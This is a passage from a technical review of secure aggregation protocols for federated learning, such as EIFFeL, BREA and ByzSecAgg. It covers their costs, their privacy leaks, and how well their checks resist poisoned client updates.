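3. The clients check the shares they received. The server then announces r, and each client posts its share of the circuit's output and of the polynomial test for every other client. From these shares the server decides which updates are valid.
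4. Each client adds up its shares of the valid updates and sends the total, and the server reconstructs the sum.

A client that finds a false share in the third round flags the sender. If more than m clients flag the same sender, at least one of them is honest, so the server excludes the sender. The server also excludes any client that flags more than m others, since at least one of the clients it flagged must be honest. In the remaining cases, the accused client posts the disputed share publicly so that everyone can check it. An honest client loses no privacy by doing this, because only malicious clients would flag it, and they already hold the shares it posts.

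Malicious clients can also lie about their results later in the third round, and the server corrects these lies with Reed–Solomon decoding, a method for repairing damaged messages. Suppose m = 1, so that each secret lies on a line, and four clients hold shares of 7 on the line 7 + 5x. Their shares are 12, 17, 22 and 27, but the third client reports 30. Three of the four reported points still lie on 7 + 5x, and no other line passes through more than two, so the server recovers 7. With only the first three clients, the server could detect the lie, because 12, 17 and 30 do not lie on one line, but it could not correct it, because each pair of points gives a different line.

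The server needs 3m + 1 shares to correct m false ones. The other n − 1 clients verify each client's proof, so with 100 clients EIFFeL can tolerate up to 32 malicious ones. The server needs half as many extra shares to make up for a missing share as to correct a false one.

The Beaver multiplication adds an exchange of messages and needs three of these reconstructions for each proof. The clients can skip it if fewer than a quarter of them are malicious. Each client then multiplies its own shares of f(r) and g(r), which gives points on a polynomial of degree 2m, and enough clients are honest for the server to decode this polynomial too.

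### What EIFFeL costs and what its check strings reveal

A client's computation and communication both grow with m·n·d, because it has to verify shares from n clients, each with d entries, and the check string for every entry has m + 1 parts. If the fraction of malicious clients stays fixed, m grows with n, so both grow with n². With 1,000 entries and 10 per cent malicious clients, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues measured a whole round at 1.1 seconds for 50 clients, 2.4 seconds for 100 and 10.4 seconds for 250. For more clients, they suggest splitting them into groups of about 250 and running the protocol in each group. The server would then learn each group's sum.

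With 100 clients and updates of 10,000 entries, a training round took 20.5 seconds and each client handled 132 MB of data. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compare this amount of data to 26 seconds of high-definition video and consider it acceptable because most clients seldom take part. An institution that joins every round would handle 66 GB over 500 rounds. The timings come from two cloud machines with a round trip of 21 milliseconds between them, so they don't include waiting for slow clients. Each client sends or receives messages 12 times over the protocol's four rounds.

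EIFFeL's code was not public, so the designers of RiseFL, a system that checks norm bounds approximately, wrote their own version. Their paper, *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, reports much higher costs for that version, also with 100 clients, 10 of them malicious.

| Entries | Whole round, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues | Data per client | Client computation, RiseFL's designers | Data per client |
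|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.4 s | 13.3 MB | 16.2 s | 125 MB |
| 10,000 | 20.5 s | 132 MB | 161 s | 1,250 MB |
| 100,000 | not measured | not measured | 1,536 s | 12,500 MB |

At a million entries the program ran out of memory. Part of the gap comes from the hardware, since RiseFL's tests ran on one thread of a laptop processor. Clients in those tests also shared every binary digit of their updates to rule out wraparound. The circuits that Roy Chowdhury and colleagues timed have about 4d multiplications for an update of d entries, too few for one per digit of a 16-bit entry. An operator who needs an exact norm bound should therefore expect figures closer to the higher ones.

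The remaining difference is that EIFFeL's check strings can reveal clients' weight updates. The strings follow a scheme by Paul Feldman, in which the string for a secret s contains s·G, where G is a public group element. Unlike a Pedersen commitment, s·G has no random part. The RiseFL paper points out that weight updates are small numbers, so anyone can recover s by trying every possible value, and a 16-bit entry has only 65,536. Because the strings are on the public bulletin board, this breaks the protection that the encrypted shares are meant to give. EIFFeL's security proof treats s·G as hiding s, which is reasonable only when s is hard to guess.

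The small field makes the leak worse. The share test works only if the group has as many elements as the field, and EIFFeL's experiments use a 56-bit field. In a group that small, standard methods can find any s from s·G in about 2²⁸ steps, which is feasible on a laptop. In their version, RiseFL's designers fixed the leak by adding a random part to the check strings and using a group of standard size. These changes make every share and check string longer, so EIFFeL's published times understate how long a private version would take.

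### Random projection and what the server then adds up

Because the overhead grows with d, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues have clients shrink their updates before sharing them. Each client uses a random projection, which replaces the update's d entries with a smaller number k of random combinations of them. EIFFeL uses a fast version that flips the signs of randomly chosen entries, applies a fixed pattern of additions and subtractions called the Walsh–Hadamard transform, and keeps k of the results.

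Take the update (3, 4, 0, 0), whose squared length is 25. If the random signs turn it into (3, −4, 0, 0), the transform gives

3 − 4 = −1, 3 + 4 = 7, 3 − 4 = −1, 3 + 4 = 7.

The squares of these four results average (1 + 49 + 1 + 49)/4 = 25. For a long update, the average over a few thousand randomly chosen results is close to the update's squared length, and the inner product of two updates can be estimated in the same way. Checks on lengths and angles therefore still work on the shortened update.

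The experiments shortened updates from 60,000 parameters to 1,000 entries for handwritten digits, and from 70,000 to 5,000 for pictures of clothing. For the largest model, a 20-layer classifier for the CIFAR-10 photographs, they shortened updates from 273,000 parameters to 10,000 entries. The figures of 20.5 seconds and 132 MB are for a 10,000-entry update.

EIFFeL's clients add up the same shares that they have checked, so the server obtains the sum of the projected updates. It must then expand these 10,000 numbers into changes to 273,000 weights. Any fixed linear rule for doing this can produce only changes in a 10,000-dimensional subspace, so the rest of what the clients learned in that round is lost. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about 7 per cent, though the loss was slight on the smaller models. Lycklama and colleagues also lost accuracy in RoFL when their clients trained only 40,000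 random combinations of the weights.

The clients could instead send their full updates through ordinary secure aggregation and use EIFFeL to check the projections, but then they would have to prove that each projection was computed from the update they sent. Even with such a proof, an attacker that knew the projection in advance could submit a huge update whose projection is zero. RiseFL prevents this by announcing its random vectors only after the clients have committed to their updates.

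EIFFeL's time and data on the full CIFAR-10 model can be roughly estimated, since both grow in proportion to the update's length. The update would be 27.3 times as long, so the 20.5 seconds would become about 9 minutes and the 132 MB about 3.6 GB per client in every round. Scaling up from the RiseFL paper's measurements of EIFFeL at 100,000 entries instead gives about 70 minutes of computation and 34 GB. Both estimates are extrapolations, and nobody has reported such a run.

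### Seven attacks and four predicates

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested four predicates, with thresholds computed from 10,000 clean images. The first is the norm bound. The second, a norm ball, limits the update's distance from a reference update. The third, Zeno++, combines the update's length and its inner product with a reference. The fourth uses the cosine similarity between the update and the previous round's combined update, which measures the angle between them. The reference is public in each case, so the inner products need no multiplications between secret values, and almost all the remaining multiplications are used to compute one squared length.

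In most of the experiments, 10 of the 100 clients were malicious. They reversed the sign of their updates, scaled them up, added random noise, or used the Min-Max or Min-Sum attack. Min-Max keeps a malicious update within the spread of the honest ones, and Min-Sum limits the sum of its distances to them instead of the largest distance. In two backdoor attacks, 5 malicious clients trained the model to read sevens as ones or to label green cars as birds. On the digit and clothing datasets, models trained with EIFFeL were about as accurate as models trained by a server that saw every update and applied the same predicate.

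The comparison shows that secret sharing and projection preserve a predicate's effectiveness, but it is weaker evidence that the predicates stop poisoning. Both backdoors target common inputs, which norm bounds also handled in Lycklama and colleagues' experiments. The test omits the kind of rare-input backdoor that got past a norm bound in those experiments. No attacker adjusted its update to the published predicate, as a real one could. The Min-Max and Min-Sum attackers come closest, but they tune their updates to those of the honest clients, not to the server's threshold.

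### How far "arbitrary" goes

EIFFeL can enforce any check that can be written as a circuit. The server can publish a new check in every round, or require several at once. To combine checks, it writes each one to output 0 on success, and clients prove that a random combination of the outputs is 0. In Ma and colleagues' comparison of secure aggregation systems, EIFFeL is the only one with generic validation.

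In practice, the range of checks is narrower. The circuit can take only one client's update and public values as input, and EIFFeL's cost estimates assume that the circuit's size is proportional to the update's length, d. A check that runs the model can require a far larger circuit.

Suppose the predicate requires the client's model to classify 100 public images correctly. The first layer multiplies secret weights by public pixels, which adds no proof work. Each later fully connected layer multiplies its weights by secret values from the layer before, so most weights require one multiplication between secrets per image. If most of the weights are in these layers, 100 images require nearly 100d such multiplications, compared with 4d in EIFFeL's measurements. The activation functions also require comparisons. Shortening the update does not help much, because the network still has to run with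 all its weights.

A client's sharing work grows with M + d, so sharing the proof for this check would take roughly 20 times as much work as sharing the proofs that Roy Chowdhury and colleagues timed. The protocol supports the check, but few operators would accept the added work.

### Proofs that simulate a computation among three parties

*Preserving Privacy and Security in Federated Learning* (Nguyen and Thai, 2022) gives a proof for a check of this heavier kind. The check looks for a backdoor by pruning, or removing neurons from the network. Backdoor neurons tend to be inactive on normal inputs, so the client runs its model on a validation set, removes the least active neuron and runs the model again. If accuracy drops by more than a threshold, the check treats the removed neuron as useful and the model as having no backdoor neurons left. This is a rule of thumb, and an attacker could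 try to put the backdoor in neurons that normal inputs also use.

The server can verify the proof alone. The method follows an idea that Yuval Ishai and colleagues published in 2007, in which the prover simulates a secure multi-party computation and lets the verifier inspect part of it. The client splits its model into three random shares and simulates three parties running the check on those shares. It records each party's view, meaning the party's share and all the messages it received, and commits to the three views. A hash of the commitments selects two views, which the client reveals. The server checks that the two views agree with each other and give the right result.

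Two views reveal nothing about the model, because the simulated protocol stays private even if two of its parties collude. If the model fails the check, the client has to falsify part of the simulation, which makes at least one of the three pairs of views inconsistent. The hash selects that pair with probability at least 1/3, so a cheating client passes with probability at most 2/3, or at most (2/3)^λ after λ repetitions.

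Nguyen and Thai timed the proof on a small three-layer network for handwritten digits. A client needed just over 5 minutes for a soundness error of 0.06 (7 repetitions) and about 7 minutes for 0.03 (9 repetitions). At the lower error, the server checked the proofs of 100 clients in 3.5 minutes. They consider these times suitable for most uses of federated learning.

An error of 0.03 is far too high for a non-interactive proof. The client computes the hash itself, so a cheating client can keep changing its commitments until the hash selects views that don't expose the cheating, which would take about 40 attempts. The algorithm as Nguyen and Thai write it is weaker still, because it hashes each repetition's commitments separately. A cheating client can therefore redo failed repetitions one at a time, averaging 1.5 attempts for each repetition. Hashing the commitments of all the repetitions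 together would prevent this. An error of 2⁻¹²⁸ would then take 219 repetitions, or nearly three hours per client at the measured speed.

EIFFeL's clients have no such second chance, because the server announces r only after they have posted their shares. An error of about one in a trillion is therefore acceptable for a SNIP. But EIFFeL requires its clients to stay online for four rounds and more than two thirds of them to be honest. In Nguyen and Thai's system, each client sends a single proof that the server can check alone.

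## Checks against a reference, and the public data they need

A norm bound limits how far a client can move the model but not in which direction. The updates (3, 4) and (−3, −4) have the same length, yet if one improves the model, the other makes it worse. To tell them apart, the server needs a reference v, usually an update that it computes itself from a small set of clean examples.

### Distance, Zeno++ and cosine similarity

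Three of the predicates that Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested in EIFFeL use a reference. The norm ball accepts an update u that lies within a distance ρ of v:

‖u − v‖ ≤ ρ,

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. If v = (4, 3), the update (3, 4) differs from it by (−1, 1), which has length 1.41. The update (−3, −4) is 9.9 away.

Zeno++ estimates whether an update would lower the model's error, or loss, on the clean examples. Here u and v are gradients, so the server moves the model against them. A small step of size γ along −u lowers the loss by about γ⟨v, u⟩, where v is the gradient of that loss. Zeno++ subtracts a penalty for length and tolerates a slight rise in the loss, so the test is

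γ⟨v, u⟩ − ρ‖u‖ ≥ −γε,

with public constants γ, ρ and ε.

The third predicate uses cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between the two vectors:

⟨u, v⟩ / (‖u‖·‖v‖) ≥ τ.

The cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25 = 0.96. Scaling (3, 4) up to (300, 400) leaves the similarity at 0.96, so the server has to limit the update's length as well. In EIFFeL, the client rescales the update u to the length of the reference v for both the cosine test and Zeno++. With ‖u‖ fixed, both tests set a lower limit on ⟨v, u⟩ and differ only in how the operator chooses that limit. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues print the inequality for the cosine test the other way round, which would accept only updates unlike the reference.

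### Proving a cosine similarity

The cosine formula contains a division and square roots, which arithmetic circuits lack. Squaring removes both:

⟨u, v⟩ ≥ 0 and ⟨u, v⟩² ≥ τ²·‖u‖²·‖v‖².

With u = (3, 4), v = (4, 3) and τ = 0.9, the left side is 24² = 576 and the right side is 0.81·25·25 = 506.25, so the update passes. Because the proof works over a finite field, the client multiplies both sides by 100 and proves the inequality in whole numbers, 57,600 ≥ 50,625. Without the sign condition, the update (−3, −4) would also pass, because its inner product with v is −24, whose square is also 576.

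The proof takes little work because v is public, so the inner product needs no multiplications between secret values and τ²‖v‖² is a single public constant. The client needs d such multiplications for ‖u‖², one more to square the inner product, and two comparisons. An L2 bound already requires computing ‖u‖², so adding the direction check takes only one more multiplication and two more comparisons. If v were also secret, the inner product would take another d multiplications.

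With a million 16-bit entries, ‖u‖² can reach about 2⁵⁰ and ⟨u, v⟩² about 2¹⁰⁰. The second value fits in a 253-bit field but not in the 56-bit field of EIFFeL's experiments. A client that has rescaled its update to the norm of v can avoid squaring ⟨u, v⟩, because it only has to prove that ‖u‖ = ‖v‖ and ⟨u, v⟩ ≥ τ‖v‖².

BPFL, the system in Nie, Li and colleagues' *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), uses the squared form and a distance limit. The circuit, as written in the paper, omits the sign condition. The distance limit makes up for this if it is smaller than ‖v‖, the length of the reference, because every vector that points away from v is at least ‖v‖ from it.

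### FLTrust, and clients that prove their own weight

FLTrust, a defence by Xiaoyu Cao and colleagues, gives each update a weight where the predicates above give a yes or no. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ByzSFL*, describe how it works. In every round the server computes v from a small trusted dataset. Client i's weight is its cosine similarity with v, or 0 if that is negative:

Tᵢ = max(0, cos(uᵢ, v)).

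The server rescales every update to the length of v and takes the weighted average. Suppose v = (4, 3) and three clients submit (3, 4), (400, 0) and (−400, −300). Their weights are 0.96, 0.8 and 0. The second update shrinks to (5, 0), and the result is (3.91, 2.18). A plain average of the original updates would have been (1, −98.7). Fan and colleagues write that FLTrust can withstand more than 90 per cent of clients being malicious, while other rules generally fail when more than half are. Those rules rely on a majority of the clients, whereas FLTrust relies on the server's data.

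Under secure aggregation the server can't compute these weights itself. In ByzSFL, each client computes its own weight, multiplies its rescaled update by that weight, and encrypts both the weight and the product. It adds a Groth16 proof that it calculated both correctly. One server checks the proofs and adds up the encrypted values. A second server, which must not collude with the first, decrypts only the two sums and divides the sum of the weighted updates by the sum of the weights. The second server also computes v. Fan and colleagues timed the steps on a desktop computer with two clients.

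| Parameters | Client encrypts | Client makes proof | Server decrypts sum | Client sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19,000 | 5.6 s | 1.3 s | 5.1 s | 9 MB |
| 76,000 | 20.2 s | 3.4 s | 20.3 s | 37 MB |
| 304,000 | 76.0 s | 8.4 s | 77.8 s | 128 MB |

Each proof is 803 bytes long and takes about 0.4 seconds to check. Almost all the data are Paillier ciphertexts, one for each entry, at more than 400 bytes each.

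The proving times look too short for a proof that must show the client encrypted the same weighted update whose weight it proved. Proving a computation with Groth16 normally takes far longer than running it, but here the proof takes a ninth as long as the encryption. Groth16 was slow even for the simple range checks that Lycklama and colleagues tried. The measured circuit probably covers the weight and the multiplication but not the encryption of each entry, so a secure version would take much longer.

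### What the public data supply

An operator can use clean data to set a threshold, compute a reference, or measure a model's loss. These uses differ considerably in what they require of the data and the proof.

A threshold is a single number, such as the bound ρ on an update's norm, so the data only have to give the right scale. The proof is the same whatever the number. Operators can also set a threshold without any data of their own, as RoFL does from the norms that clients report.

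The reference v has d entries, and the server must recompute it in every round because the gradient depends on the current model. The server also has to send v to every client along with the model, which doubles the download. The public data have to give the right direction in a space with thousands or millions of dimensions.

To pass a loss test, the client would prove that its new model has low loss on the clean examples, which requires a very large circuit that runs the whole network on each one. Zeno++ avoids this by using the gradient to predict the change in loss, but the prediction is accurate only for small steps. Even an exact loss test would miss a backdoor that responds only to inputs absent from the clean examples, because the attacker designs it to preserve normal accuracy.

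### Attackers know the reference too

A client cannot prove anything about the inner product ⟨u, v⟩ of its update u and the reference v without knowing v. The server can't give v only to the honest clients, because it doesn't know which ones they are. A malicious client can therefore start from v and add a harmful component at right angles to it until the similarity falls to the threshold τ. If updates can have length at most L, the harmful component can have length up to √(1 − τ²)·L. That is 0.44L for τ = 0.9 and 0.14L for τ = 0.99, compared with L under a norm bound alone. A threshold of 0.9 thus shortens the longest possible harmful component by a little more than half, and a much larger reduction requires a threshold very close to 1.

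FLTrust has no threshold, but the same calculation applies. An update at an angle θ to v gets the weight cos θ, and its harmful part is sin θ times the length of v. The weighted harmful part is largest at 45 degrees, where it equals half the length of v. Fan and colleagues argue that an arbitrary update would get a very low weight and have negligible influence, which holds for random vectors but not for an update deliberately aimed at 45 degrees.

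The server could withhold v until clients have committed to their updates. In BPFL, clients submit their masked models before they download the round's reference. An attacker then has to guess v, but the current model and some ordinary data are enough for a fair guess. Honest clients also can't check in advance whether they will pass.

Publishing v can also expose the trusted data. Because v is an update like any other, attacks that recover training images from clients' gradients may also work on it. ByzSFL sends clients the validation dataset itself during setup, so Fan and colleagues assume that the dataset has low privacy sensitivity. A hospital running the server, for example, could not safely use its own patients' records as trusted data.

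### How BPFL and Veri-CS-FL use a reference model

The server in BPFL trains a reference model on 200 images. Each client proves that its model has a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the reference and lies within a set distance of it. The distance limit is 0.93 for the simpler image datasets and 30 for the CIFAR-10 photographs. For LeNet-5, a small image classifier, a one-time setup by a trusted party took 65 seconds. A client needed 28 seconds to produce each proof, and the server checked it in 0.24 seconds.

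Nie and colleagues ran five attacks against BPFL with 50 clients. The attacks lowered accuracy by less than 6 per cent on three datasets whose images were divided at random among the clients, and by less than 10 per cent on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters that differs from client to client. Most of the protection probably comes from the distance limit, because BPFL compares whole models rather than updates. For example, if the current model is (30, 40) and the reference model is (30.4, 40.3), a malicious client that goes the opposite way submits (29.6, 39.7). The malicious and reference models have a cosine similarity of 0.99998, despite their opposite updates, because both are still close to the current model. The distance between them is 1.0, so a limit of 0.93 would catch the malicious model.

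BPFL does not protect the clients' updates from the server, although Nie and colleagues present a proof of privacy. All clients add the same secret mask r to their models, and they reuse it in every round. The server also holds the global model with this mask, so it can subtract that from a client's masked model to get the client's exact update. For example, if a weight in the global model is 10 and r is 40, the server holds 50. A client that trains the weight to 12 sends 52, and the server subtracts 50 to get the update, 2. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the server can subtract one client's masked model from another's, but say that no known attack recovers data from such a difference.

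Veri-CS-FL, described in *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), uses a reference to save bandwidth. The server trains a benchmark model on 400 clean examples and broadcasts it. Each client sends a hash of its model, the model's cosine similarity with the benchmark and a 128-byte proof that this score is correct. The server then asks only the N highest-scoring clients to upload their models, unmasked. Wang and colleagues measured the proofs on models of up to 4,096 parameters, far smaller than those in the other systems.

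Wang and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits with 20 clients, whose images had four different levels of noise. Choosing only the 4 highest-scoring clients gave the highest accuracy, over 90 per cent, and did better than choosing 4 at random. None of these clients was malicious. A malicious client could return the benchmark with a slight harmful change and score almost 1, above honest clients whose own data moved their models further from the benchmark. Four such clients could take all four places. A client could also get credit without training, known as free-riding, by copying the benchmark, which would give it a perfect score and a valid proof, although Wang and colleagues write that the proof prevents free-riding. Their design assumes that clients train honestly and leaves checking this to other proofs.

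### Clean data that resemble the clients' data

For EIFFeL's experiments, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues took 10,000 random images from each training set as the public data and divided most of the training sets among 5,000 clients. With the MNIST digits, each client had 10 images, so the server had a thousand times as many as any client, all from the same source. They defend the assumption of a clean public dataset as common in machine learning and privacy research, and add that the dataset can be small and labeled by hand.

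Labelling by hand makes the labels correct, but the operator still has to find examples like those of the clients, and operators often choose federated learning because they can't collect such examples. Choi, Rachuri and colleagues (2025) object in *SLVR* that public data may not exist and is only useful if it represents the clients. It also goes out of date, for example when a hospital joins from a region with different patients or an outbreak changes the patients of an existing one. When the clients' data shifted from handwritten digits (MNIST) to photographed house numbers (SVHN), earlier secure systems lost 30 per cent in accuracy, and in some tests they made no progress. Choi and colleagues propose a rival system that checks updates on clients' private data.

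A skewed reference can make the server reject honest clients. Suppose v = (4, 3) again, and one hospital's patient data lead it to the update (0, 5). The update's cosine similarity to v is 15/25 = 0.6, so it fails a threshold of 0.9. Under FLTrust it would get a weight of 0.6, less than the 0.8 of the client that submitted (400, 0). The check does not distinguish a malicious client from an honest one whose data contain something the server's data lack. Tightening the threshold leaves a well-informed attacker less room but also excludes more honest clients.

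Wang and colleagues reply that honest updates, even from unusual data, generally point in roughly the same direction as the others, while malicious ones point sideways or backwards. They add that ranking clients avoids a rigid threshold. The first argument supports requiring positive similarity, but not a limit of 0.99. A malicious client that knows the benchmark also has no reason to send an update that points sideways. Their formula compares whole models, so it doesn't directly measure the direction of updates.

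The experiments provide little evidence of how much skew a check can tolerate. The tests of EIFFeL, BPFL and Veri-CS-FL used 10,000, 200 and 400 trusted examples respectively, all drawn from the same pool as the clients' data. On FEMNIST, Wang and colleagues sampled their 400 examples from the whole dataset, so the benchmark reflected many writers. These results suggest that a few hundred examples can be enough for small image models if the sample comes from the same pool as the clients' data. They don't show what happens when the sample lacks a class of images or comes from another source. The larger loss on FEMNIST in the tests of BPFL hints at the problem. Nie and colleagues attribute it to greater variety among honest models, which makes any threshold harder to set.

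### References and bounds from earlier rounds

The previous round's combined update can replace a reference computed from clean data, as in EIFFeL's cosine predicate. Every client can compute this update by subtracting one global model from the next, so the server publishes nothing new and needs clean data only for the threshold.

This reference is only as good as the previous round. If attackers turn the combined update in a harmful direction, the honest updates that would repair the damage point the other way in the next round and may fail the test, while further attacks pass. The first round has no reference. If the server picks a few hundred phones out of a million each time, successive rounds use different people's data, so even honest updates may agree poorly with the previous combined update.

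*Aion* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a norm bound. To keep pace with shrinking honest updates, it multiplies the bound in each round by the ratio of the latest global gradient's size to the previous one's. Both sizes include a term for the masks that covered the gradients. If the size fell from 10 to 8, a bound of 5 would become 4. The operator still has to choose the first bound. Attackers who stay within the bound but all push in the same direction could enlarge the global gradient, and with it the next bound.

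Aion checks client updates without zero-knowledge proofs. Each client adds a single mask to its update and sends the result to a group of aggregators, which measure the length of the masked update directly. An update that is far too long remains so when masked, because the mask's entries cannot exceed a set fraction of the largest entry in the previous global gradient. Liu and colleagues report that Aion completely resisted poisoning in their tests, even at a poisoning rate of 50 per cent, and that the check added little overhead.

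The small masks also weaken privacy, because they don't cover the whole range of possible messages as ordinary masks do. If Aion's masks lie between 0 and 0.05, aggregators who see a masked entry of 0.30 know that the true entry is between 0.25 and 0.30. In the phone-keyboard example, they could tell that the user had typed the word. Wider masks would hide more, but they would also add more to the length that the aggregators measure, so the bound would have to be looser.

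## Rules that compare clients with one another

A server with no clean data can still look for outliers, because honest clients train the same model and their updates tend to be similar. Machine-learning researchers have designed many rules that do this for servers that can read every update. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that a server that combines updates with fixed weights, as in averaging, cannot tolerate even one malicious ("Byzantine") client, because a client that knows what the others contribute can submit an update that brings the total to any value it wants.

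### Four rules and five clients

Suppose five clients submit single-entry updates of 2, 4, 5, 8 and 50, and the server allows for one malicious client. The average of all five is 13.8, while the four honest clients average 4.75.

Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, a rule under which the server uses a single client's update. *ByzSecAgg* (Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and Caire, 2023) defines an update's score as the sum of its squared distances to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of clients and m is the most that can be malicious. The server uses the update with the lowest score. If five clients, at most one of them malicious, send the updates 2, 4, 5, 8 and 50, each update is scored on its two nearest neighbours. Those of 4 are 5 and 2, so its score is 1 + 4 = 5. The updates 2, 5, 8 and 50 score 13, 10, 25 and 3,789, so the server uses 4. Multi-Krum averages several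 low-scoring updates. Krum requires n > 2m + 2, so it needs at least five clients to tolerate one attacker.

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each entry separately. The trimmed mean, described in *Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee* (2021), drops a fixed fraction of the largest and smallest values of each entry and averages the rest. A clustering filter sorts clients into groups and discards the suspicious group. Lesaignoux and colleagues apply a simple version to similarity scores. It starts with the average as the dividing line, then repeatedly moves the line to the midpoint between the two groups' averages until the line stops moving. Here the line moves from 13.8 to about 27.4 and stays there, so 50 is the only value in its group.

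| Rule | Updates used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | all five | 13.8 |
| Krum | 4 | 4 |
| Median | 5 | 5 |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | 4, 5, 8 | 5.67 |
| Two clusters, larger one kept | 2, 4, 5, 8 | 4.75 |

These rules have known weaknesses even when the server sees every update. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with honest gradients −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and malicious gradients −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1, so the model moves the wrong way. Against Krum, the attackers can all submit the same small vector pointing against the honest average. If there are m attackers among 2m + 3 clients, each copy's score contains only two non-zero distances, because the copies are at distance zero from one another. With enough clients, the server picks a copy.

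The rules also work less well when honest clients differ. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that, for a close variant of Krum, the squared distance between the output and the honest average is at most 6(1 + m/(n − 2m)) times the honest updates' mean squared distance from that average. In the example the factor is 8, and the output could be as much as 6.1 away from the honest average of 4.75. *zPROBE* (Ghodsi, Javaheripi and colleagues, 2022) cites tests on handwritten digits in which Krum's accuracy fell from 91.6 to 53.1 per cent, and the median's from 91.9 to 78.6 per cent, when clients held uneven shares of the data. Plain averaging's accuracy barely changed.

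### Why one client cannot prove the result

A client cannot prove from its own update alone that a trimmed mean will keep that update, because the result depends on the other clients' updates. Suppose the server drops the highest and lowest updates, and one client's update is 8. The server keeps 8 if the other updates are 2, 4, 5 and 50, but drops it if they are 2, 4, 5 and 6. The client's secret and public inputs to the proof are the same in both cases, so a proof system that let it prove the claim in the first case would also let it prove the claim in the second, where it is false, and would therefore not be sound.

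A client can't prove how its update compares with the others from published commitments alone, because the commitments hide their contents and the client can't open those of other clients. It can do so only if somebody first releases a value computed from the other updates. Otherwise, the parties have to compute the rule jointly, for instance on shares held by non-colluding servers, or one party has to see all the updates and prove the result.

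### BREA: distances computed from shares

*Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (So, Güler and Avestimehr, 2020) describes BREA, a system in which the clients compute the distances that a single server needs for multi-Krum. Each client rounds its update to whole numbers and gives every other client a Shamir share of it. Suppose two clients hold the updates 4 and 8 and share them on the lines 4 + 3x and 8 + 5x. Clients 1, 2 and 3 receive 7, 10 and 13 for the first update and 13, 18 and 23 for the second. Each client subtracts one share from the other and squares the difference, which gives 36, 64 and 100. These are points on the parabola (4 + 2x)², whose value at 0 is 16, the squared distance between 4 and 8.

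The clients do this for every pair of updates and send the results to the server, which corrects false ones by Reed–Solomon decoding, as in EIFFeL. The server then runs multi-Krum on the distances and announces the clients it selected. Each client adds up its shares of the selected updates and sends the sum to the server, which decodes the total. If the server announces only one or two clients, honest clients can refuse to send their sums.

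In tests by So and colleagues with 40 clients, up to 12 of them malicious, a model trained with BREA converged about as fast as one trained with ordinary averaging. But BREA needs at least 2m + 1 + max(s + 2, D + 2T) clients, where m is the number of malicious clients, s the number of updates selected, D the number of clients that may drop out, and T the number that may pool their shares without learning anything. With 40 clients and m = 12, the server can select at most 13 updates, and T is at most 7 even if nobody drops out. If all 12 malicious clients pooled their shares, they could rebuild every honest update. EIFFeL avoids this by using the same limit for malicious and colluding clients.

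BREA's check strings follow the same scheme as EIFFeL's and reveal small entries in the same way.

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compared BREA with EIFFeL on updates of 1,000 entries, with 10 per cent of clients malicious. They found BREA 2.5 times slower with 50 clients, 5.2 times slower with 100 and 18.5 times slower with 250. At 250 clients, a round would take over three minutes with BREA and 10.4 seconds with EIFFeL. BREA's server has to decode a distance for each of the 31,125 pairs of clients, using results from many clients each time, so this part of the work grows with the cube of the number of clients. By their formula, the cubic term does not depend on the length of the update, so the gap should narrow for larger models. BREA also compares clients with one another, which EIFFeL cannot do.

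### What the distances give away

BREA's server learns the distance between every pair of updates as well as the sum of the selected updates. Even without colluding with anyone, it can tell which clients resemble each other, for example which hospitals have similar patients.

If the server knows one client's update and its distance to another, it knows only that the other lies somewhere on a sphere, which in a million dimensions leaves that update almost entirely undetermined. Ghodsi and colleagues therefore overstate the leak when they write that if even one client colluded with the server, all updates would be revealed. Two colluding clients, however, can expose the first entry of every other client's update. Suppose an honest client has the update (3, 4), and the colluders submit (0, 0) and (1, 0). The server learns the squared distances 25 and 20 and computes (25 − 20 + 1)/2 = 3, the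 honest client's first entry. In the phone-keyboard example, that could be enough to tell who had typed a particular word. Each further colluder exposes another entry. In their paper, So and colleagues place collusion between the server and clients out of scope.

### ByzSecAgg: shorter shares, same disclosure

A BREA client sends every other client a share as long as its whole update. In ByzSecAgg, Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues cut the update into K pieces and put all of them into one polynomial, so a share is only as long as one piece. The difficulty is that squaring such a polynomial mixes the pieces. They solve this with a second polynomial that contains the pieces in reverse order, a technique from coded computing. If two updates differ by (3, 4) and K = 2, the polynomials for the difference are 3 + 4x and 4 + 3x, leaving out the random terms that hide the secrets. Their product is

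(3 + 4x)(4 + 3x) = 12 + 25x + 12x²,

and the middle coefficient is the squared distance, 9 + 16. The random terms affect only higher powers of x. The other coefficients would reveal products such as 3·4, so the clients also add random polynomials that leave only the middle coefficient intact.

Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues calculate the communication for 1,000 clients and a model of 21.8 million parameters, allowing for 100 malicious clients, 100 colluding ones and 200 dropouts. K can then be as large as 200. By their formulas, each client sends about 220 million field elements when K is 200, compared with 21.8 billion in BREA. At 32 bytes per element, a client would still send about 7 GB in every round. They report no running times.

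Each commitment in ByzSecAgg covers a whole piece of an update, so for K = 200 a client publishes 998 group elements however long its update is. The commitments depend on public parameters made from a secret number. Anyone who knew that number could change an update after committing to it, so the clients must trust whoever ran the setup. The commitments also contain no randomness, so an observer can test guesses about a piece's contents. Guessing thousands of entries is usually infeasible, but an observer can recognise a piece that is entirely zero. Such pieces may be common in models where most words in the vocabulary go unused.

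The server still learns the sum and all the pairwise distances. Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues allow the server to collude with up to T clients, but their privacy definition lets it learn whatever the selection rule needs. The attack with (0, 0) and (1, 0) therefore works here too, without violating the definition.

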